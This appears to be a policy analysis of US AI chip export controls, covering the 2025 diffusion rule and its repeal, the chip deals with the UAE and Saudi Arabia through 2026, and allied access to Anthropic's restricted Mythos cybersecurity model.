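The rule divided the world into three groups (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive advanced chips in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on to outsiders. Licence applications for exports to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau faced a presumption of denial. About 120 countries fell into a middle group, for which BIS would generally approve exports up to a cap and refuse them above it.

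The cap was 790 million units of processing performance per country for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it, and neither did orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer. The White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the great majority of orders were this small. However, the 50,000 chips allowed under the cap would fill only half of a large data-centre campus.

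### How a country could raise its allowance

Poland was in the middle group, so its cap was 50,000 chips. If its government signed an agreement aligning its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with those of the United States, BIS could double the cap.

A Polish data centre company could also apply to become a "national validated end-user". Its own allowance would have risen from 40,000 chips in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company whose chips stop counting against its host country's cap once the company gains this status.

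| What Poland does | Chips allowed by 2027 (as H100s) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 |
| Its government signs an agreement | 100,000 |
| One Polish company also gains trusted status | 420,000 |
| Two Polish companies do | 740,000 |

These are upper limits, and Poland would still have had to find the chips and the electricity.

The company would have had to end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, report its chips and customers twice a year, and let BIS review its records on site. An accredited auditor would have had to certify every year that its data centres met the security standard that the American government sets for its own sensitive cloud services. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company also had to explain how it would verify that the chips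 had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

The rule let BIS add requirements for companies in riskier places but did not provide for waiving any. A company's trusted status generally depended on an agreement between its government and the US government, and BIS could revoke that status if either government ended the agreement. Even a trusted company could not train a closed frontier model in Poland without separate permission.

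### Competition to accept conditions

Countries competed for the data centres of American cloud companies, because the rule limited how many chips those companies could place abroad. Unlike the countries in the bargaining example, they were not bidding for one fixed allocation, since a country's cap did not shrink when its neighbour signed an agreement.

A large American company could apply for a "universal" status that let it build almost anywhere without further licences. In return, it had to keep at least half of its advanced chips in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. A company with a million chips could therefore place up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in each country. Four countries could use up that share, leaving none of the company's chips for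 the more than one hundred others.

A government that wanted to be one of the four had good reason to sign an agreement early, because BIS could stop these companies from operating in a country whose agreement had ended. Chip makers with long backlogs would probably also have preferred a buyer that had standing authorisation to one waiting for a licence.

No country could win this competition by offering fewer safeguards, because BIS had fixed the minimum. The rule also did not let a country obtain a larger cap by offering investment or arms orders. When recipients can offer only compliance, competition among them should raise safeguard conditions, and the rule came close to creating that situation.

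There is little evidence that countries tightened their safeguards to gain access to chips under the rule, because it lasted only four months. Its list of countries that had given the necessary assurances was empty at publication. A Swiss technology policy expert told Swissinfo that Switzerland should offer the United States "additional guarantees". In April 2025 Switzerland aligned its export controls with those of its main trading partners, but the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025) gives the reason as deadlock in the international control regimes, not chips.

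### Objections from allies and companies

The rule explained how to raise a cap but not how to join the top group, and allies complained most about being left out of that group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle group. Members of the parliament objected that this divided the single market. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

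Poland protested to the American ambassador within two days. Its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, later said that the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason for placing Poland in the middle group, according to a news report reposted on Froggyweb. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that countries in that group should forget about developing their own superintelligence (Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025)). His conclusion was fair, given the limits on training frontier models in those countries.

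Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips, about a fifth of the new cap. Its operators had enough chips for the time being, but told Swissinfo that the limits might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. The Swiss government hired the American law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access, and newspapers reported that the contract also covered lobbying against American tariffs (Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*).

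Most Israeli institutions would have bought too few chips to need a licence. But ministries worried that American cloud companies would build elsewhere and that Israeli founders would start their companies in unrestricted countries, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. The defence ministry hurried its purchases. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, for a waiver in February 2025. A senior American official said the administration could not start making exceptions on a matter of national security, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025).

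Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and the American chip industry's trade association also protested, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*. Microsoft and other technology companies urged President Trump to spare allies. Because these companies had sales at stake, they would probably have opposed even a well-designed cap.

### The case for the rule

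The rule's defenders argued that chips reached China through third countries, so controls on China alone would not be enough. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan also wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and close allies while American AI spread elsewhere (BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025)). BIS said a three-year plan would make the controls predictable for companies. The White House added that small buyers would get chips faster than before.

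The customs records that suggest smuggling through Malaysia, a middle-group country, support the concern about diversion. Giving Poland the same cap is harder to defend. According to Globes, the restricted allies were believed to lack laws to stop technology leaking to China and Russia, but the US government published no reasons for its treatment of individual countries.

### The repeal and what remained

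BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the repeal on the grounds that the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The public comment period was still open for three more days, according to the Federal Register (2025).

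BIS then went back to enforcing the earlier licence requirements. The regulations still required a licence for every destination, but according to the July 2026 Federal Register notice, BIS enforced this only for certain countries and companies. The countries were those in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes, except for close partners in those groups. The companies were those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated.

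Poland, Switzerland, Israel and, at that point, Malaysia could therefore continue buying chips with no cap. The United Arab Emirates was in Country Group D:4 and still needed licences, whose terms it negotiated separately.

The repeal also left exporters asking whether the November 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents still applied. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved that requirement into its new worldwide one, which BIS then stopped enforcing. Some Chinese AI companies bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and one source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands (Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*).

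On 31 May 2026, a year after the repeal announcement, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied. The guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using chips they already had, at least "until further notice". BIS did not define a bona fide operator, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) points out. If the source's estimate is roughly right, this confusion let through more chips than the diffusion rule would have allowed several middle-group countries combined. The confusion arose because BIS put an old rule inside a new one and then suspended the new one by press release, not because anyone had bargained for it.

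Congress had no formal chance to vote down the announcement because the Commerce Department did not submit it for review. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, concluded that the department should have done so, since a blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule. The department replied that it had only begun the process of repeal, but the GAO knew of no further steps it had taken. BIS sent a replacement rule for White House review in February 2026, then withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)).

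### Why the conditions went

Recipients did not bid these conditions down. A country could not have made itself more attractive to Washington by promising weaker security than its neighbour. Allies complained instead, and the repeal helped countries on the same day whether or not they had lobbied. The allies' complaints probably had some influence, since BIS cited damaged relations, but Netanyahu's individual request had failed three months earlier.

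Better security does not explain the repeal either. The United States had been asking Israel since 2021 for rules against technology leaking to China. In February 2025 Globes reported that the Israeli government had not made them a priority and that Washington was likely to demand them in exchange for chips. The May announcement lifted the cap and included no demands on Israel.

Chinese competition influenced the debate more than the market. Polish experts warned that the cap could push countries towards Chinese suppliers (Polskie Radio, *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits*, 2025), and the Trump administration spoke of maintaining American dominance in AI. But Huawei could offer very few chips, and on the day of the repeal BIS warned companies about the risks of using its Ascend chips, which made the chips less attractive.

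Washington was looking for ways to get more from chip buyers, whereas a supplier giving way to a rival should be getting less. Reuters reported that scrapping the rule's country groups could make chips a stronger bargaining tool in trade talks, according to CTech's *Trump considers AI chip policy shift that could loosen limits on Israel*. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 in return for 25% of the revenue (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The diffusion rule had offered chips in return for security measures alone, and its repeal let the government ask for other things.

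The best-documented cause of the repeal is concern for American companies. BIS cited the rule's burden on them, and the Commerce Department told the GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". The change of president made this concern decisive, but the new administration kept the rule for almost four months and seems to have acted when the compliance deadline forced a decision.

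BIS had promised a replacement rule without giving its terms, so allies still had reason to seek their own. Trump visited Saudi Arabia the week of the repeal, and the kingdom was negotiating directly over chips. Israel was at the bottom of the administration's priorities, according to Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*.

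## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: chip export terms from 2024 to 2026

Once BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, most US partners could buy AI chips without a licence. Older controls on the Gulf still required licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so each negotiated its own terms with Washington. In 2023 the Emirates' leading AI company was cutting its Chinese ties to try to get advanced chips. By July 2026 it could import them without a licence. Saudi Arabia got the same approval as the Emirates in November 2025, but the July 2026 easing did not cover it. The two countries had been in the same export control group and wanted the same chips from the same supplier, so the differences in their treatment help separate the possible causes.

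### What G42 gave up for its first chips

G42 is a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. American officials suspected G42 of links to blacklisted Chinese companies and reportedly raised this with Sheikh Tahnoun in June 2023, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. That year G42 reached a private understanding with BIS that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024).

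G42 sold its stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in other Chinese technology companies. It also removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. G42 told American researchers who visited in late 2024 for CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. One of its representatives admitted that much of the hardware had already lost value.

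In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo partly brokered the deal, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). The deal included an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (Microsoft, 2024), which despite its name is a contract between the two companies. It covers cyber and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identities. Microsoft (2025) says it changed the draft agreement in response to suggestions from both parties in Congress.

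The contract is secret, but CSIS collected some terms that reporters had learned. G42 may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. Contractors for the US Defense Department test the Microsoft-operated data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit. G42 told the researchers it had exceeded its obligations, for example by adopting over 100 controls from a US government security standard. Many of these controls are standard at commercial data centres, and the researchers could not judge how well they would stop a government's hackers.

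The Emirates kept its own condition that foreign authorities not be able to read its health data, which Emirati law generally requires companies to store inside the country. Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, built an encryption layer on top of Microsoft's cloud so that American authorities could obtain the data under the CLOUD Act but could not read it. This is consistent with the expectation that a recipient that can pay should be able to keep the conditions it cares about. The encryption might also make it harder for an American inspector to see what a customer is doing.

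It was less clear how far G42 had separated from China. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that its Chinese stakes had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun. The state telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei, and the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang that month. One Emirati strategist told the CSIS researchers that a complete break with China was "anathema".

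In return, the Biden administration licensed Microsoft to bring in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s. Microsoft, not G42, held the licences, so an American company ran the hardware. G42's concessions came from direct American pressure. Rivalry with Saudi Arabia can't have played much part, because the kingdom's AI company, Humain, did not exist until 2025.

A G42 executive told CSIS that complying with the safeguards made the company's prices too high and that it was losing customers to companies without such strict controls. The executive wanted the United States to apply the same requirements to companies around the world. Emirati officials also resented being in Country Group D:4 with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. One said the government hesitated to cut more ties with China until Washington explained how the Emirates could earn a better classification.

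### The framework of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, with 1 gigawatt in the first phase. G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it.

The public version of the agreement, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, has four short paragraphs, which promise "robust US security standards" without listing any and set up a working group. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that the two governments would tighten checks on customers, and that the computing power would go only to American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". A few weeks later Commerce Secretary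 Howard Lutnick told Congress that allies could buy chips if an approved American operator ran the data centre and an approved American company ran the cloud.

The White House said the Emirates would finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and would align its national security rules more closely with American ones, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The Emirates had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Fortune (2025) puts Emirati GDP at roughly $540 billion, so the pledge averages about a quarter of that each year. The Emirates has not broken the pledge down by project.

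The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. At one point before Trump's trip, the plan had been about 100,000 a year for the whole country. Some American officials thought the government got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the agreement lacked detailed security conditions, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). Outsiders can't check these complaints because the detailed terms are secret, but they came from people inside the government, and the few public terms don't contradict them.

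Saudi Arabia's deal was smaller. It would get about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips, as part of a $600 billion package with the United States, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips. By that estimate, Saudi Arabia's whole allocation was about as many chips as the Emirates could import in a year.

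### A dollar of investment for a dollar of chips

The first Nvidia licences for the Emirates under Trump became public in October 2025. They covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for American companies, including Oracle, and none for G42. Under the May agreement, the Emirates would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips shipped to it. A US official told Bloomberg that the licences came after the Emirates had made concrete plans for a matching amount of investment.

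Microsoft says it received its licences in September 2025 and was the first company to get them that year. They allowed chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, almost three times what it already had in the country, under what it called "updated and stringent technology safeguards". If that description is right, the safeguards on American-run data centres had not weakened by the autumn of 2025, even though far more chips were coming.

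However, the matching rule gave Washington a reason not to insist on audits. If BIS holds back $1 billion of chips because an audit is late, the United States also has to wait for $1 billion of Emirati investment. The diffusion rule did not create this incentive, because a country could earn a larger allowance only through security measures.

On 25 October the Financial Times reported that American intelligence from 2022 suggested G42 had given Huawei flight software technology. The Chinese military used the technology to improve its air-to-air missiles, according to FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that wanted the Gulf exports slowed. The intelligence predated G42's break with Chinese partners, so it doesn't show that G42 broke its later promises.

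Twenty-five days after the Financial Times story, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 itself. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them. The department published nothing more on the terms. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who supports the sales, called the requirements vague and urged the government to publish the details so that other buyers would know what was expected of them.

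The November approval seems to have relaxed Lutnick's earlier condition, since the buyers were now Gulf companies, though the secret terms may still have required an American operator. The numbers were modest in any case. G42's share under the May plan would have been 100,000 chips a year, and 35,000 GB300s would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts.

### A stronger safeguard on offer

While it waited for chips, G42 offered the United States more oversight than any published condition required. It began piloting a system that the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls a Common Operating Picture. The system uses cryptography to track the work on G42's American chips and shows American partners in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised it to Congress as a voluntary step.

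If the system works as the embassy describes, it would detect forbidden remote use much sooner than occasional inspections would. But the embassy has an interest in describing it favorably, and nobody independent has published a test of it. Because the system is voluntary, G42 could also withdraw it once it had its chips.

The UAE also joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on secure supply chains, in January 2026. By May, its ambassador had confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

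### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates out of two restrictive country groups, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missiles, and into A:5, the group for close partners (Federal Register). Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that this is odd because the Emirates belongs to none of the four international export control regimes.

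The new status alone does not let anyone in the Emirates import advanced chips. BIS wrote a separate licence requirement for the country into its rules, then exempted the recipients on a list. A shipment needs no licence only if the buyer who finally receives it and every end user are on that list:

- All Emirati government agencies are on it, including the armed forces, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not covered.
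- G42 and Core42 are on it until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI are on it with their subsidiaries, and their approvals have no end date.

BIS said in the notice that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again like any other company. It did not define the phrase. The regulation contains only the expiry date, which BIS can change by issuing a notice. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. This could give the US government more power over the company than it had through licences, or very little power if G42 only moves its legal headquarters and keeps the same people in charge.

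Another company can ask to join the list. BIS weighs the company's compliance record, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule does not give the Defense Department a formal role in that decision, although the department normally reviews export licence applications.

One sentence of the notice concerns MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also heads. It states that BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the Emirates. This policy statement is not part of the regulation, and MGX's shipments still need licences, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

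Some changes had little to do with AI. Certain restrictions on support for Emirati missile and drone work ended. According to Squire Patton Boggs, Emirati government agencies also appear to qualify for a licence exception for exports of hacking and network surveillance tools, a change BIS did not highlight. The change matters because DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm, took part in covert hacking of journalists and human rights activists. G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter after a 2019 scandal.

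The table compares the Emirates' terms before and after the rule.

| Condition | Before 10 July 2026 | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips going to G42 and Core42 | Required | Not required until 6 April 2027 | Loosened for nine months |
| Licence for chips going to government agencies | Required | Not required | Loosened |
| Licence for chips going to the eight American companies | Required | Not required | Loosened |
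| Licence for chips going to other companies | Required | Required, with favourable review for MGX | Stayed |
| Bans on forbidden end uses and end users | In force | In force, except for some on missiles and drones | Mostly stayed |
| Matching investment in the United States | Dollar for dollar | Reaffirmed by the Emirates | Stayed |
| American operator for each data centre | Lutnick's stated policy in 2025 | Absent from the rule | Loosened, unless a secret term requires it |
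| Security and reporting terms in the 2025 licences | Secret | New licence-free shipments carry none | Loosened by an unknown amount |
| Microsoft's security contract with G42 | Secret | Secret | Unknown |
| G42's live tracking of its chips | Voluntary pilot | Absent from the rule | Unknown |

The secret terms are also the most important ones for preventing diversion. A licence requirement by itself only gives BIS a chance to impose conditions, so how much oversight the Emirates has escaped depends on whether the 2025 licences required live monitoring and regular American visits or just an annual letter.

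### The Commerce Department's case and its critics

The Commerce Department presented the change as recognition of a military partner. The United States had named the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a title only India then shared. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Emirates had also supported Operation Epic Fury, the American part in the war with Iran. The department cited the Emirates' own export controls as well, and the bureau officer stationed there who works with local authorities to stop smuggling.

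There is a reasonable security argument for the design. BIS trusts named organisations rather than the whole country, so it can remove a company from the list without changing the country's status. Exporters must still check that a shipment is not for a forbidden purpose. Squire Patton Boggs notes that BIS can revise the arrangement at any time. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, said the new status would strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

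Critics objected that the United States had given up its best source of control and got very little in return. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions attached to its earlier shipments. It finds no new Emirati security commitment and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. The US government would also have less information about the data centres, which could make it harder to protect the weights of American models running there.

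The article's phrase "near-unfettered access" is an overstatement, because G42's approval expires in April 2027 and the bans on certain users remain. The article was right that the licences had contained the conditions limiting Chinese customers' remote access. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 has since restored part of that protection, but an exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customers. Without reports from G42, an American chip seller may know little about who rents the chips after delivery.

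The Commerce Department's evidence of better security also doesn't cover everyone who benefited. G42 had removed equipment, accepted audits and built a tracking system. The Emirati armed forces had taken no comparable steps publicly, and their pilots had trained with China's two years earlier. Yet their approval has no expiry date, while G42's does. Better security could explain part of G42's treatment, but not the exemption for the whole government.

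### What Saudi Arabia got

Until July 2026, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were in the same missile-related export group. In November 2025, G42 and Humain got the same number of chips in the same announcement, which described the security terms for both in one sentence. The announcement coincided with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to the United States, according to Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025).

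Humain had received at least some of its chips by December 2025. G42 had a longer record of removing Chinese equipment and had offered a tracking system, but it had received only a first batch by the summer of 2026. The extra safeguards therefore brought G42 no obvious advantage over Humain in quantity or speed. They may only have offset greater initial American suspicion of G42's Huawei ties.

The July upgrade went to the Emirates alone. Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, called the country the first Arab nation with A:5 status. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the same, which suggests they had not publicly asked by then. Saudi chip purchases still needed licences after the rule for the Emirates took effect.

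There is no public evidence that either country tried to win chips by offering weaker safeguards than the other. Such an offer would have made little sense, because the United States demands resale bans and inspections, and a Gulf state gains favour by accepting them. G42 offered more safeguards, including a tracking system. Humain has published no equivalent, although the secret terms of its licence might contain one. Rivalry between the two countries probably did not weaken supplier conditions, and it may have encouraged G42 to offer more than it otherwise would have.

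### Could Huawei have sold the chips instead?

The Trump administration often argued that China would fill any gap the United States left. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", and that Biden's had pushed these countries towards China. If he was right, the United States was competing with China as a supplier and had to relax its terms to keep the business.

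Huawei tried to sell chips to the Emirates. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company was offering potential customers a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, an older model, and remote access to better systems in China, but had made little progress. Sacks took the offer as a reason to move faster, while other officials saw its small size as proof that Huawei could not compete.

The production figures support the second group. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to public reports collected by Just Security in 2025. The forecast for 2025 was another 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 of the newer 910C. The United States had offered the Emirates alone up to 500,000 chips a year, more than Huawei's forecast output, and each American chip was more powerful. Chinese buyers also wanted everything Huawei could make. Malaysia's plan for what would have been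 the first Ascend deployment outside China involved 3,000 chips. Even if the forecasts were far too low, Huawei could not have equipped the Abu Dhabi campus. Its expected output for 2026 was less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

Chinese AI models were a more serious alternative. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that American technological leadership was the main reason they were willing to break with China on AI, and executives at two American AI companies had said that Alibaba's latest model made them reconsider the size of that lead. But Alibaba had released the model for anyone to download, and a customer can run it on Nvidia chips. Even with better Chinese models, the Emirates would therefore still need American chips, at least until Huawei can supply its own in bulk.

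Emirati diplomats did not publicly present their country as having another offer. "We are not hedging," Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said of its choice of American technology. Diplomats may have been less categorical in private. But a buyer that had bargained with a Chinese offer would usually pay less, and the Emirates instead reaffirmed its promise to match the value of its chips with investment.

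The China argument is stronger over the long run. Microsoft executives told CSIS that once the Emirates had built on American cloud services, switching to Huawei would become too difficult. CSIS's researchers doubted this, since a company with G42's money could hire engineers to make the change. If Microsoft is right, early sales would protect the American position for years, and an official who believed this might accept weaker conditions now even without a serious Chinese offer. That would be the supplier's strategic judgement, and an agreement among recipients would not have changed it.

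### War, money and lobbying

The war with Iran best explains the timing of the July rule. American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026, the Emirates helped, and Commerce cited that help in the first sentence of its announcement and in the Federal Register notice. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Later in July, Saudi Arabia got a nuclear agreement without the enrichment ban it had long resisted, so Washington was making concessions to both of its main Gulf partners.

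The war had meanwhile made the Emirates a worse place for data centres. Iranian drones and missiles hit sites there and in Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. A Just Security article estimated the effect by assuming a six-month construction delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. On those assumptions, building in the Emirates would probably earn less than building in the United States. Before the war, the Emirates had a small advantage in speed, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months against 24 in the United States. The Emirates therefore got its best terms when it had less to offer as a host, which fits a political reward better than competition among American companies to build there.

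But the war came too late to explain what happened in 2025, when Washington planned for five times as many chips and then began selling to G42. Investment is the best-documented reason for those decisions. A US official said openly that licences followed the Emirati investment plans, and the Commerce Department reportedly pressed the Emirates to deliver on their pledges before it authorised sales. Saudi Arabia had also promised money. In the bargaining example, a supplier that cares less about conditions takes payment instead. The Emirati case comes close to this, although the 2025 licences may have been strict, in which case Washington took the money first and gave up its conditions later.

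American companies gained from each step, and some had asked for looser rules. In January 2025 Brad Smith of Microsoft called the promotion of American AI exports a "critical priority". But the industry was divided. Elon Musk reportedly opposed the Emirati deal because it favoured OpenAI over xAI, and Anthropic supported the diffusion rule. xAI was on the approved list by July 2026, which removed one objection. There is little public evidence that companies lobbied for the July rule in particular. BIS expected the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, but that figure is a poor guide to the value of the chips involved.

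### MGX and the stablecoin

The most serious accusation is that Emirati money reached the president's family. The Emirati firm MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with USD1, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) explains that USD1 is issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. The issuer of such a currency normally earns interest on the dollars that back it. At an interest rate of 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

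Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42, also paid about $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family set up with relatives of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Just Security reports that the purchase came before the November 2025 approvals. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the July rule and called for Lutnick to testify about it.

This evidence does not prove that the payments led to the rule. The Commerce Department publicly gave several reasons for it, and the Iran war and the investment pledges could explain most of it without any private payment. The sentence on MGX is harder to explain, because BIS gave a military or security reason for the other parts of the rule but none for promising favourable treatment to an investment company. BIS also required every other unlisted company to go through ordinary review. MGX may have had a legitimate need for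 servers, since it invests in AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States.

If the payments did influence the decision, the Emirates would have paid for looser conditions with money that the American public never received. The usual test of whether a supplier got something in return would then give the wrong answer, because an outsider would count the payment as a gain for the United States. Stricter terms from other chip suppliers, or an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, would not prevent such a trade. Congress could investigate, and Just Security expected more scrutiny if control of Congress changed in November, which it did.

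The Emirates' new terms may still affect other recipients. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Other countries therefore have no published list of conditions that would earn them the same treatment. The firm expects the Emirati rule to serve as the template for other Gulf or strategic partners, and such a partner might conclude from it that a military alliance and large investments matter more than a tracking system.

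## Allied access to Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic rationed access to its Claude Mythos models in 2026, and later the US government did too. Allied cybersecurity agencies wanted to use the models to find weak points in their own countries' systems. Allied testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), wanted to examine the models for dangers before release. Pre-release testing is a recipient condition.

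### Why Anthropic rationed the models

Nearly all software contains mistakes, some of which let intruders in. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds such flaws better than most human specialists and can write code to exploit them. The same skill could help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them.

Software flaws also take longer to fix than to find. Somebody has to check each report, warn whoever maintains the software, write a fix and get users to install it. By early June the model's first users had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have targeted every flaw that nobody had yet fixed.

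Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a restricted access programme, to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model only for defence, which restricted them little, since they had joined to protect their own systems. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reports that they shared $100 million in usage credits. The programme's limits mainly disadvantaged the organisations that Anthropic left out. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be short.

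Most early partners were American. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes that Anthropic also let AISI test the model. British financial institutions got access before anyone in the European Union. Britain probably got early access partly because it had trained testers. AISI later joined the US government and private testers in trying to break the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of the model, and Anthropic cited that work when it defended Fable's safety. In the bargaining example, each audit reduced the supplier's payoff by 3. An audit that helps a developer defend its product may instead benefit the developer overall, and then the developer has no reason to favour a country that asks for fewer audits.

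### Secrecy about the flaws

The first contracts also limited what partners could reveal. For example, a bank that found a flaw in a free software library could protect itself, but might be barred from warning the many other companies that use the library. Gizmodo reported that Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected to such limits in a letter to Anthropic, arguing that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

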